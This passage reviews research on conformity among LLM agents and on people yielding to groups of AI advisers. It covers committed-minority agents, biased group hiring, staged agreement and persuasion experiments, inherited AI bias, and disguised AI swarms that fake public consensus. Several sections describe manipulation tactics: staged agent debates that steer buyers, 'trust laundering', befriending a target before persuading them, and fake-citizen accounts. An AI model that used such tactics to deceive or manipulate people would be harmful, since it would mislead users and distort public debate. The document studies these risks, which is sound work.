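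Berjawi and colleagues' comparison does not establish their conclusion that exchanging arguments makes a minority more powerful than the classical model predicts. The formula used λ = 0.5 for the neutral agents, which pulled them back towards their first opinion in every round. The Llama agents' prompt contained only their latest opinion, so nothing pulled them back to their first one. Setting λ to 0 would have been a fairer match, and the formula then also predicts that everyone ends up at +2, though more slowly. The figures for the formula also look too high. With ten fixed agents it should give about 0.34, not 0.47, which would make the gap to Llama a little wider.

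The neutral agents' language changed too. Berjawi and colleagues compared their reasons with those of the fixed agents, using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Similarity rose with the number of fixed agents and was already substantial with four or six, even on topics where opinions had moved only moderately. But with many fixed agents, similarity was highest on AI safety rules, where opinions moved least, and lowest on climate, where they moved most. Someone who read only the messages could therefore believe that the agents agreed more than they did.

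This finding needs a better test. The researchers measured similarity only in the last round, so they can't tell whether an agent picks up the vocabulary before the opinion. They also report low similarity for groups without fixed agents, although those groups have no fixed agents' texts to compare with. They used only one small model, with fixed agents on only one side.

Fixed agents can have an effect that lasts after they leave. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to 50 ordinary Gemma agents, then removed them. The ordinary agents kept the new view. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model with λ = 0.5, they would have returned to a mix of their original views. On renewable energy, even 225 fixed agents had no lasting effect. The 35 agents were a large minority, but De Marzo and colleagues found that for some pairs, fewer than one fixed agent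 for every ten ordinary ones was enough. An agent reacts to the opinions it sees, so an attacker could also have the same effect with fewer agents that post more often.

### Stopping the search too early

Agents can also end up with the same bias by sharing accurate information. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, simulated a job market with ten managers and ten groups of candidates. In each round, every manager hired someone from one group and found out whether the hire had succeeded. Some managers learned only from their own hires, while others saw all ten managers' actual choices and results.

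The simplest managers were programs that followed the rules of probability. Each program counted the successes and failures it had data on for each group, starting from one of each. After one success it estimated the group's success rate at 2/3, and after one failure at 1/3. It then randomly drew a plausible success rate for each group, from a wider range when it had few results, and hired from the group with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, leads a program to try unfamiliar groups at first and settle on the best ones later.

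When one group really was better, programs that shared results found it about 170 rounds earlier than isolated programs did. But sharing also led a few groups to get more than half of the jobs, and some to get less than 1%, when all groups were equally good.

A manager gets new evidence only about the groups it hires from. Suppose the first hire from group A succeeds and the first from group B fails, both by chance. An isolated manager may then neglect B, but another will have had the opposite luck and neglect A. Managers who share their results all see the same outcomes, so they all favor A. Further hires from A would soon correct a mistaken estimate of that group, but a mistaken estimate of B persists because few managers hire from B again.

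Gao and Bai ran the same test with agents based on GPT-4o and with 2,000 people recruited online. They measured concentration by entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of hires from group k. Raising 2 to the power H gives a number that is easier to interpret, the number of equally favoured groups that would produce the same entropy. With ten groups, it equals 10 when hires are split evenly among them.

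| Managers | Rounds | Gain from sharing when one group is best | Groups, learning alone | Groups, sharing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability programs | 1,000 | 2.1% | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o agents | 200 | 4.75% | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| People | 50 | 17.0% | 8.5 | 3.0 |

The last two columns cover equally good groups. GPT-4o agents that shared results made about 80% of their hires from a single group and varied least from run to run, so Gao and Bai call them the most biased of the three. The agents were clearly more biased than the programs, but the comparison with people is less certain because the agents had four times as many rounds in which to concentrate their hiring. The agents also received ready-made summaries of the results, because GPT-4o is not built for such calculations.

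Another preprint of this work, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, also tested hiring professionals. The professionals showed the same two effects, so their experience did not remove the bias.

Sharing results makes a group both efficient and biased because it ends the search sooner. This saves wasted attempts when one option is best, but when several are equally good, the group drops most of them without having learned anything true about them. Only candidates from the neglected groups lose out, and the employer may never notice, because when the groups of candidates were equally good, programs that shared results had practically the same success rate as isolated ones.

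*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) presents an economic model in which unprejudiced firms learn from one another's past hires which signs of skill to trust in each group. A minority supplies less data, so a chance error can make its members look less skilled than they are. If firms then hire only from the majority, they never collect the data that would correct the error, and they keep missing good workers.

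A model can also form such a preference on its own. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a game from Princeton and the University of Chicago in which single models hired people from four invented ethnic groups, all equally capable. According to *AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* (快刀青衣, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, the models sorted the groups into different jobs within 40 rounds and scored 1.39 on a measure of segregation, compared with 0.84 for people. The direction of the bias varied from run to run, and reminders to be fair did not solve the problem.

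This fits with the even markets that isolated managers produced in Gao and Bai's study. The study measured concentration across all ten managers together, so the market would look fair even if each manager had a different arbitrary favourite. Sharing gives the managers the same favourite, so a candidate rejected by one has no better chance with another.

### When is it reasonable to follow?

An agent should often change its answer when others disagree. Suppose it is right 99% of the time on yes-or-no questions, which gives its answer odds of 99 to 1. An answer from an agent that is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3, and when independent agents agree, their odds multiply. Five such agents that all give the opposite answer reach about 69 to 1, which is not quite enough to outweigh the first agent's 99 to 1. Six reach about 161 to 1, so the first agent should switch. But if the six share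 so many mistakes that they count as only two independent opinions, their combined odds are about 5 to 1 and the first agent should keep its answer.

In Bellina and colleagues' visual tests, the models had no information about how reliable the other participants were, or about their own perfect record on such images. It was reasonable to give the others' answers some weight, but not to end up agreeing with them almost every time, because the models could check the image themselves.

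Models also seem to follow their peers at the wrong moments. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* had a model answer a question, then showed it simulated answers from peers. These turned it away from right answers more easily than from wrong ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* tested groups in which the decisive facts were scattered among the agents. According to 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese-language summary of that work, the groups found the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than one agent that had all the facts. Telling the agents to be more sceptical led them to dismiss correct objections, while more openness made them easier to manipulate.

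Research on people shows that copying can be a good strategy even for those who understand little. In *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, participants made simple judgments and passed them on to the next "generation". Many seemed to follow a simple copying rule, which under the right conditions lets a population combine its evidence almost as well as perfect calculation would.

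Copying can even help a group keep exploring a risky option. People who have bad luck with such an option tend to drop it, so they never learn that it pays better in the long run. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* tested these choices with 185 people on their own and 400 in groups of two to eight. Its model shows how a tendency to copy common choices can help a group avoid this mistake, because an unlucky member sees others still taking the risk and tries again. Copying did not help Gao and Bai's managers in this way, because they had all seen the same bad luck.

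## Do people give way when several AIs agree?

People often change their answers when several AIs disagree with them. This can be reasonable when the AIs give a good argument or are right more often than the person. Conformity becomes a problem when the number of AIs that agree sways people more than the evidence justifies. Four experiments with about 1,050 participants help to separate justified changes of mind from conformity, though each lasted only one session.

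### The same arguments from more voices

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, isolated the effect of the number of agents by keeping the arguments the same. Just over 90 people discussed two questions online: whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads, and whether violent video games make young people violent. Each person talked with one, three or five agents and knew that they were AIs. The agents supported the person's view on one question and opposed it on the other. Agents in a group took turns presenting the arguments that a lone agent presented by itself.

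On a six-point scale, people who faced three opposing agents moved 0.51 points towards them on average, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Better arguments can't explain this difference.

People who faced three or five opposing agents also felt more pressure to agree, rating it at about 3.8 out of 7, compared with 2.9 for a single agent. But they did not report being more influenced by the agents' information, and roughly a third found the opposing arguments convincing however many agents there were. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the larger groups had more normative influence but no more informational influence. Participants were right not to treat extra agents as extra evidence, since all the agents drew on the same script, but three agents still swayed them more than one did.

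How the system presented the agreement may have added to the pressure. A host agent led each discussion, and one participant recalled that the host's remark that all three agents agreed "for a split second made me feel like an outsider". Another participant compared the five agents to a clique at school.

Five opposing agents did not change opinions significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents felt like an attack on people's freedom to decide, so people resisted, a reaction psychologists call reactance. But they did not measure reactance, and report no significant difference between three and five agents. With only about 30 people in each group, the apparent peak at three may be due to chance.

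Agents that agreed with a person could also make that person's opinions more extreme. Five supportive agents moved people's opinions 0.58 points further from the middle of the scale, compared with 0.13 points for three agents and 0.25 for one. Only the difference between five and three was significant, so it is unclear whether a supportive group does more than a single supportive agent.

### When the advisers are often right

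Song and colleagues' agents argued for an assigned position, so their agreement was not evidence that the position was right. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied advisers whose agreement was informative. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, 260 of them for the main experiment. Each person read 50 short profiles and answered the same question about each one: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet their partner again. They answered once before seeing any advice and again afterwards.

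The advice came from one, three or five AIs. Each was a decision tree, a simple program that makes a prediction by working through a series of questions about the profile, rather than an agent built on a language model. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each prediction based on the three details that had influenced it most. Every tree was right on 35 of the 50 profiles (70%), and none had access to another's prediction.

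Before seeing advice, people were right 64% of the time. On the income task, their final accuracy averaged 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% with one adviser to 68% with three. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

By one simple standard, people often deferred too little. Anyone who always copied a single adviser would have scored 70%, but the typical person with one adviser scored 64% on the dating task. When people disagreed with a single adviser, they switched to its answer 43% of the time on the dating task and 33% on the reoffending task. Adding advisers did not make them switch significantly more often.

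Agreement among the advisers did matter. The table shows what people did when their first answer differed from those of all three advisers or only two.

| Task | Kept a right answer against all three | Kept a right answer against two | Corrected a wrong answer after all three disagreed | Corrected a wrong answer after two disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
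| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

People who had the right answer usually abandoned it when a panel of AIs unanimously gave a wrong one. Tsuchiya and Baba call this overreliance, but the same willingness to switch also led people to correct more of their own mistakes, and they can't know in advance which unanimous panels are wrong. Whether they switched too often depends on how often the panel was right when it disagreed with them.

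A rough calculation suggests that they did switch too often on the income task. Let p be the share of disputes with a unanimous panel in which the panel was right. People's final answers should then be right in a share

0.90p + 0.21(1 − p)

of those disputes. The reported share is 57%, so p is only about one half. People switched in 84% of these disputes although the panel was about as likely to be wrong as they were. The estimate is rough because the published rates are averages over participants, but it fits another result. On income, unanimous advice did not make people significantly more accurate, probably because they had already done well on those profiles. It did raise their confidence, from 3.9 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 6.

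On the other two tasks, people became more accurate after unanimous advice, so giving way helped on balance.

Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the advisers agreed, which weakens these comparisons. The trees were probably unanimous more often on easy profiles, so some of the difference between unanimous and split panels may come from how easy the profiles were.

People gave way without feeling much pressure. The groups with several advisers rated it between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6 on average. Tsuchiya and Baba tested 18 possible links between how often people switched and either how much pressure they felt or how intelligent they thought the AIs were. Three were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The participants' comments suggest that some felt they had to go along with the majority, while others treated it as a vote. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct,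 so I followed it".

Tsuchiya and Baba tested another 88 people, each with three advisers. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy nor how often people followed the advice.

### What one dissenter changes

An adviser that disagrees with the others can reduce conformity, as a single ally did in Asch's experiments. On questions about reoffending, people switched their answers 67% of the time when all five of Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers contradicted them, but 38% of the time when one of the five took their side. The rate fell from 65% to 42% on dating questions. It also fell on income questions, from 88% to 74%, but that difference was not significant.

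Some of this change is justified, because four advisers against one are usually weaker evidence than five against none. A dissenter makes people more likely to keep their wrong answers as well as their right ones. On the reoffending task, people corrected 68% of their wrong answers after unanimous advice, but only 35% when one adviser dissented.

People can therefore follow the majority too rarely. When four of the five advisers disagreed with them about whether someone would reoffend, the majority was usually right, but people's final answers were right only 37% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. They must have been right even less often in these disputes before the advice, because advice from panels with one dissenter raised people's overall accuracy on this task.

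A three-to-two split among the advisers helped people least. Their accuracy did not improve on any task, and their confidence fell significantly on two. Some people said that disagreement confused them.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested a different kind of ally, an agent that seemed to be in the same position as the participant. A GPT-4.1 agent tried to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second agent called Yuu joined the conversation as another target of persuasion. Yuu began by raising doubts. In two groups it said it agreed in the third of five turns, and in the other it remained doubtful to the end.

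When Yuu remained doubtful, people's attitudes changed 0.36 points less on a five-point scale than when they talked with the persuading agent alone. One sceptic was enough to make good advice, in this case to eat properly, less persuasive, though that would be useful if the advice were bad.

### Facts and values

*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared questions of fact with questions of value. In the experiment, 127 people in the UK and the US each discussed one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one value statement, such as "Customers must always leave a tip at restaurants". Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 at the start and after each of four rounds of messages from three GPT-4o agents.

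In one group, all three agents opposed the person throughout. In another, a lone dissenter opposed the person while the other two agents supported them. The last group began the same way, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

Lee and Lee measured how far opinions moved in either direction, and also the net movement towards the opposing side. These averages over the four rounds follow from the coefficients of their statistical model:

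| Agents | Facts: distance moved | Facts: net movement | Values: distance moved | Values: net movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three opposed | 31 points | 12 towards opposition | 11 points | 4 towards opposition |
| One opposed throughout | 24 points | 13 towards opposition | 11 points | 2 away from it |
| Opposition grew from one to three | 18 points | 3 towards opposition | 11 points | 5 away from it |

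On factual statements, a united majority moved opinions the most. Lee and Lee compare groups using g, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. The united majority moved opinions more than the growing opposition did, with a g of 0.68 after the first round and between 0.97 and 1.06 after the later ones, a medium to large difference.

These figures also count people who moved away from the agents, so they don't show that the majority persuaded people. Net movement towards a united majority was about the same as towards a lone opponent, and Lee and Lee found no reliable differences in net movement between the groups. On the factual statements, 46% of people who faced a united majority switched sides at least once, compared with 26% who faced one opponent and 37% who faced a growing opposition, but differences of this size could be due to chance.

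Another comparison shows how noisy the results are. The groups with one opponent and the groups with growing opposition had the same arrangement of agents during the first two rounds. Yet after the first round, people in the one-opponent groups had moved about 12 points towards the opposing side on factual statements, while people in the growing-opposition groups had moved only about 1 point, a gap that only chance can explain. Because no supporter had changed sides in those two rounds, the early values of g compare a united majority with a lone opponent.

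The experiment also doesn't show how much of the movement was justified. Half of the factual statements were true, and the agents opposed whatever the person had chosen, so they argued against right answers as well as wrong ones. Lee and Lee's measures don't separate the two cases.

The difference between facts and values is clearer. People moved around two to three times as far on factual statements as on value statements when they faced a united majority or a lone opponent. This makes sense because agreement among several advisers can be evidence about what a koala is, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a person should care about tipping. The same difference may help explain why, in Song and colleagues' results, three agents moved people more than one did on whether video games cause violence, but not on whether to allow self-driving cars. The first question is largely factual,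 while the second also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, but two topics are too few to settle whether this explains the result.

### Staged agreement and the suspicion of it

Anyone who controls several agents can decide in advance when they will agree. A seller could have three agents disagree about insurance plans at first, then gradually settle on the most expensive one. The staged debate would look honest to the buyer.

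The growing opposition in Lee and Lee's study was a staged agreement of this kind, because the program changed the agents' instructions on schedule. Some people took the changes as evidence. One wrote, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." On factual statements, the net movement towards the opposing side among people who faced growing opposition was close to zero after the second round and about 8 points after the fourth, but the change over time was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose more clearly, and by the end it had risen more than that of people who had faced one opponent throughout (g = 0.77). Growing agreement may therefore make people more confident in their answer even when it doesn't change their answer.

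Sasaki and Inaba's Yuu also followed a script. Yuu expressed doubts in the first two turns, which made people accept the advice less than those who talked with the persuading agent alone. When it announced its agreement in the third turn, their acceptance rose sharply. The rise suggests that people copied Yuu, but some of it may just be a recovery from the effect of its earlier doubts.

The final attitudes support this reading. Compared with having no second agent, Yuu's agreement led to 0.27 points more attitude change if it had chatted with the person before the persuasion began, and 0.16 points less if it hadn't. Neither difference was significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a persuaded companion strengthens persuasion, though it does show that a doubtful one weakens it.

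Among people who saw Yuu agree, those who first had a friendly five-turn chat with it changed their attitudes by 0.43 points more than those who had not. An attacker might therefore gain more by having one agent build a relationship with the target than by adding another unfamiliar agent.

Two features of the experiment could exaggerate the effects. Before the conversation, participants practised judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion, which may have drawn their attention to the moment when Yuu did. The questions also changed from how people ate to how they would like to eat. Most people would probably like to eat better than they do, so all groups would show some change even without persuasion, but this doesn't explain the differences between groups.

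Staged agreement can also backfire. Some of Lee and Lee's participants became suspicious when all three agents took the same position. One wrote, "It looked coordinated or scripted; why is no one raising a counterpoint?" *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee's shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that people who suspected coordinated pressure often strengthened their original view.

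The counts in that paper don't suggest that a united majority causes more of this hardening. On factual statements, 7 of the 41 people who faced a united majority were more convinced of their original view in every round than they had been at the start. So were 6 of the 43 who faced a lone opponent and 8 of the 43 who faced a growing opposition. On value statements, the figures were 7, 18 and 18 respectively. Hardening was most common where two agents had supported the person at first, so support may have contributed more than opposition did.

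Lee and Lee warn that someone could exploit resistance by having agents present crude or extreme objections to a belief in order to strengthen it. They also describe "trust laundering", in which one agent introduces a false source and others repeat it until it seems well established. Their experiment tested neither tactic. They recommend that agents which agree should give different reasons so that their agreement seems less artificial, but this would also make staged agreement harder to recognise.

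### Why the experiments disagree about evidence

Song and colleagues conclude that people don't treat agreement among AIs as evidence, while Tsuchiya and Baba present their results as a counterexample. Both can be right, because the groups of AIs behaved differently. Song and colleagues' agents never disagreed, so people couldn't use their agreement to tell a good position from a bad one. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers made separate predictions and often split, so people could learn something when they agreed. People therefore had reason to give a unanimous panel more weight, although those on the income task seem to have given it too much.

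People also seem to judge independence by how agents behave. Some of Lee and Lee's participants dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and thought the dissenter was more independent, although all three ran on the same model. Others found a dissenter persuasive when it gave exact dates and definitions, but stubborn when it repeated itself. Such signs are easy to fake, so a person who sees three writing styles may infer three independent opinions, even if one model produced them all from the same document.

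A change in stated opinion also may not carry over to a decision with real consequences. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a study on charitable donations, participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but they donated about as much after AI advice as after human advice or none.

This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. Participants had little to resist, because the AI and human advisers recommended almost the same amount on average, about £36, and the AI had adapted to each person's own view. The study also used one adviser at a time, so it can't show what people would do if five AIs urged them to give twice as much.

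Tsuchiya and Baba, Song and colleagues, and Lee and Lee all paid a fixed amount, so participants lost no money by answering wrongly. A grants officer who must justify rejecting an application might check a unanimous recommendation from a panel of AIs more carefully than the participants did, or might find it safer to follow the panel and share the blame.

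## What happens when agents join people's discussions?

When people and agents are in the same group, each can adopt the other's views. In one experiment, agents adapted to people when there were few agents, and people adapted to agents when there were many. In other experiments, people picked up a bias from an AI and kept some of it when they judged alone. There is much less evidence about how agents affect public opinion.

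### Forty rounds with one shape

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whose wording a group adopts when people and agents play together in groups of 24. Everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, a program paired the players at random, and each player described the figure in one English sentence. Both partners then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. Higher scores earned people more money, so they had a reason to match but no reason to prefer any particular description. People knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents were playing.

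The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity between all the players' final sentences, with 1 for identical ones.

| Agents | People | Share of agents | Final agreement | Compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0% | 0.695 | – |
| 3 | 21 | 12.5% | about 0.75 | 8.0% higher |
| 8 | 16 | 33.3% | 0.534 | 23.1% lower |
| 12 | 12 | 50% | about 0.59 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 | 6 | 75% | 0.725 | 4% higher |

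With three agents in the group, the agents moved further towards the people's wording than the people did towards theirs, although three agents are too few to rule out chance. In groups with eight or more agents, the people moved further than the agents. Chen and colleagues think agreement fell in the middle groups because neither side adapted fully to the other.

The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on very different descriptions. With 3 agents, players described a rabbit, using words such as "sit", while with 18 they listed triangles and squares. A language model rated how much each description compared the figure to something real, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 with 3 agents and 0.05 with 18. Chen and colleagues consider the geometric descriptions worse because earlier research suggests that people find such wording harder to remember and reuse,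 but they did not test this on newcomers.

We can learn little about the people from the high agreement in the group with 18 agents, because 153 of its 276 possible pairs consist of two agents and only 15 of two people. The agents' sentences resembled one another before the game began, so the group could score high even if the people agreed with nobody. Chen and colleagues adjusted each player's score for habitual style, but these adjustments add up to zero across a group, so they don't change its average. Their separate measure of movement is better evidence that the six people came closer to the agents.

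Each row of the table describes a single group, and every group saw the same figure. The dip at one third could therefore partly reflect who happened to be in that group. The significance tests can't rule this out because they compare individual players. All the agents came from one model family, Qwen2.5-VL. The general pattern is plausible, but these percentages aren't reliable safe limits for a real committee.

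### Whose words and whose ideas?

According to Chen and colleagues, the eight agents that made up a third of their group contributed 60.7% of its final words. That figure is easy to misread, because it allows for the size of each side. The researchers took every word that appeared in all of the last five rounds and counted who had used it in the first three rounds after it came up. They then calculated

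s = (u_A/p_A) / (u_A/p_A + u_H/p_H),

where u_A and u_H are the numbers of uses by agents and by people, and p_A and p_H are their shares of the group. A score of 50% means that an average agent contributed as much as an average person. At 60.7%, an average agent used the lasting words about one and a half times as often as an average person did. Since there were twice as many people, the agents' raw share was roughly 44%. That is more than their third of the group, but less than half.

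The agents had less influence on what the descriptions were about. Chen and colleagues sorted the sentences into clusters with similar content and scored the clusters in the same way. The agents' score was about 36% with eight agents, so people still had more say in how the group saw the figure, but it reached 100% with 18 agents.

### Why the agents had so much pull

Because the agents all ran on the same model, their first descriptions were far more alike than people's, and they changed little afterward. People adopted more of their partners' wording in the first 20 rounds than agents did, and changed their habits more over the whole game.

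A person who meets several agents in a row therefore reads much the same sentence each time, while other people's sentences vary. Even someone who gives every partner equal weight will drift towards what the agents write. The committed agents in the naming game had a similar effect, but their programmers had fixed their answers, whereas Chen and colleagues only told the agents to earn as many points as possible.

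The researchers tested this explanation with three more groups of 8 agents and 16 people. The last column shows the agents' influence on content divided by their influence on wording, so a value above 1 means they shaped the content more than the wording.

| The eight agents | Final agreement | Content relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate their partners | No significant change | 0.34 |
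| Told to keep their own wording | 9.6% lower | 1.30 |
| Smaller model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Stubborn agents got more of their ideas into the result, but their groups agreed less. More yielding agents had less influence over the content and did not improve agreement. Chen and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to the smaller model's inconsistency, since people cannot converge on an agent's description if it keeps changing. That group still agreed slightly better than people did on their own, so a group can be one-third agents without falling into disagreement. But each result again comes from a single group, so some of the differences may be chance.

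### Did people mind?

After the game, people looked back at nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description. Their ratings were almost half a point lower on a five-point scale when they thought an AI had written the description, and higher when the description was close to the group's average.

The aversion to AI reversed among the six people who played with 18 agents, but they agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. Chen and colleagues conclude that people conformed without being persuaded, and that hiding which members are agents removes a useful resistance.

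The questionnaire can't fully support the point about hidden agents, because someone may guess that an AI wrote a stiff list of triangles precisely because they dislike it. The conformity may also have been sensible, since the game rewarded matching and three quarters of the group were agents. A committee that discusses grant rules has a different aim, and a member who copies the majority there may withhold an important objection.

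Adding people to a group of agents can also help. Hashemi and colleagues mention an experiment in which networks revised stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while mixed networks of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. The researchers also cite preliminary results suggesting that mixed networks end up less polarised as opinions spread.

### How people learn a bias from an AI

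An agent's influence may last after it leaves the discussion. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this with a task that has a right answer. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these answers then classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

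The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent as well as slightly biased. Glickman and Sharot tested an extreme case in which the answers had nothing to do with the faces and 53% of them were "sad". A program that has to match as many answers as possible does best by always answering "sad". Their program did this, turning a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 50. When they instead used correct answers and switched 3% of them to "sad", the program's bias stayed at 3 points.

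In the last step, 50 new people judged each set of faces, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. The share of "more sad" judgments they made before seeing the program's answer rose from 49.9% at the start to 61.4% in the final block of trials. They had learned the program's bias and applied it before seeing its answer.

People who saw other people's answers showed no such drift. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot swapped the labels. "More sad" answers rose to 55.3% by the end when they presented the program as a person, and to 54.6% when they presented people's answers as an AI's. Both the program's stronger bias and the label "AI" therefore contributed to the drift.

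Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop with a "snowball effect", but they tested only one round of it in this experiment. They did not train a second program on the newly biased answers, so they have not shown that the bias would keep growing.

The same kind of learning can improve people's judgment. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points shifted people's estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large. They may therefore not notice a bias they have absorbed in this way.

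The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. Participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no increase. The result shows that one-sided pictures can influence people's choices, but not whether it matters that an AI made them, because no group saw an equally lopsided set of ordinary photographs.

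### After the AI is switched off

Glickman and Sharot did not determine how long such effects last. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) had already found that people who worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical diagnosis repeated its mistakes after it stopped helping. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) compared people who had received this kind of help with people who had never received help.

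In the last of their new experiments, 243 people classified tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to which of two colours was more common. The AI gave good advice except on samples that were 60% dark and 40% light, which it always got wrong. The table shows how often people made mistakes on those samples.

| Group | First phase | Second phase, no AI for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI help, no warning | 35% | 24% |
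| AI help, with a warning that AI can make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| No AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

People who had received AI help without a warning made four times as many mistakes in the second phase as people who had never had help. They could have avoided these mistakes by looking at the colours, which were clearly visible. They also tended to make the AI's mistake on samples with equal amounts of both colours, which the AI had never judged.

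The warning barely protected people while the AI was giving advice. It may have helped them recover in the second phase, but even then the gap between warned and unwarned people was not statistically significant. The wording of a warning may matter. In an earlier experiment in the same series, people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong followed its bad advice less often than people who received no figure. Telling people that 80% were correct had no clear effect.

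Each session in the last experiment took about 13 minutes, so it showed only that the bias lasted a few minutes after people stopped using the AI. Two separate teams have now found this lasting effect with different tasks, which makes it more credible, but both used simple visual judgments. A grants officer who reads applications with an AI for months might absorb more of its bias, or might learn where the AI makes mistakes.

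Whether people become more or less biased also depends on what the AI advises. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal*, asked 782 people to choose character traits that fitted photographs of strangers. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than before, while advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias but had a weaker influence. People could see the advice as they chose, so these results don't show whether either change would last.

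### Have forecasters absorbed AI's errors?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this influence outside the laboratory, on the forecasting site Metaculus. People there estimate the probability of events such as elections or scientific breakthroughs, and the site combines their estimates into a community forecast. Spiro first had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters when averaged. People who consulted different models would still have picked up many of the same errors.

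Spiro then took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and compared the community's forecasts from just before its release with those from early 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards the truth, as expected when news comes in. After allowing for this shift towards the truth, the community had closed about 2% of the gap between its old forecasts and the models' answers, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 7%.

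This is weak evidence that people resist AI's influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. And the forecasters could not have consulted these three models in early 2023, because the models came out later. A better test would use forecasts from 2025 or 2026 and the models people could use at the time.

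### Can disguised agents fake public agreement?

The people in Chen and colleagues' groups knew that they might be talking to an AI. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) worry about swarms of agents that hide that they are AI. One operator could run thousands of accounts that pose as ordinary citizens and seem to reach the same opinion independently. Real citizens might then adopt that opinion because they believe most of their peers hold it.

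Suppose 200 residents discuss a new road online and split evenly. If an operator adds 100 invented residents who all oppose the road, two thirds of the participants seem to be against it, although no real person has changed their mind.

Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated a script, so platforms could find them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents to vary their style, adapt to each community, learn which messages work and stay active for long periods. Their paper also describes harms that can occur even if nobody changes their mind. Once people suspect that many accounts are fake, they may accuse real users of being fake or stop taking part. If invented discussions end up in the training data of later models, those models may present the claims of the network's operator as common opinion.

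Evidence from past campaigns gives good reason for scepticism, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge much of it. Field experiments have found modest changes in attitudes, if any. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. A sceptic can conclude that reaching people and changing their minds is difficult, and that cheaper text helps with neither. Campaigns in Taiwan and India used AI-made fakes in 2024, but that doesn't show that the fakes changed any votes.

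Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian campaign depended on human labour, blunt messages and slow adjustments, and that language models remove these limits. They also point out that the models have changed deeply held beliefs in laboratory studies. This is a fair reason not to forecast the effects of AI agents from the 2016 campaign. But participants in laboratory studies have agreed to pay attention, unlike users who scroll past a post, so the reply doesn't fully resolve the problem of reach.

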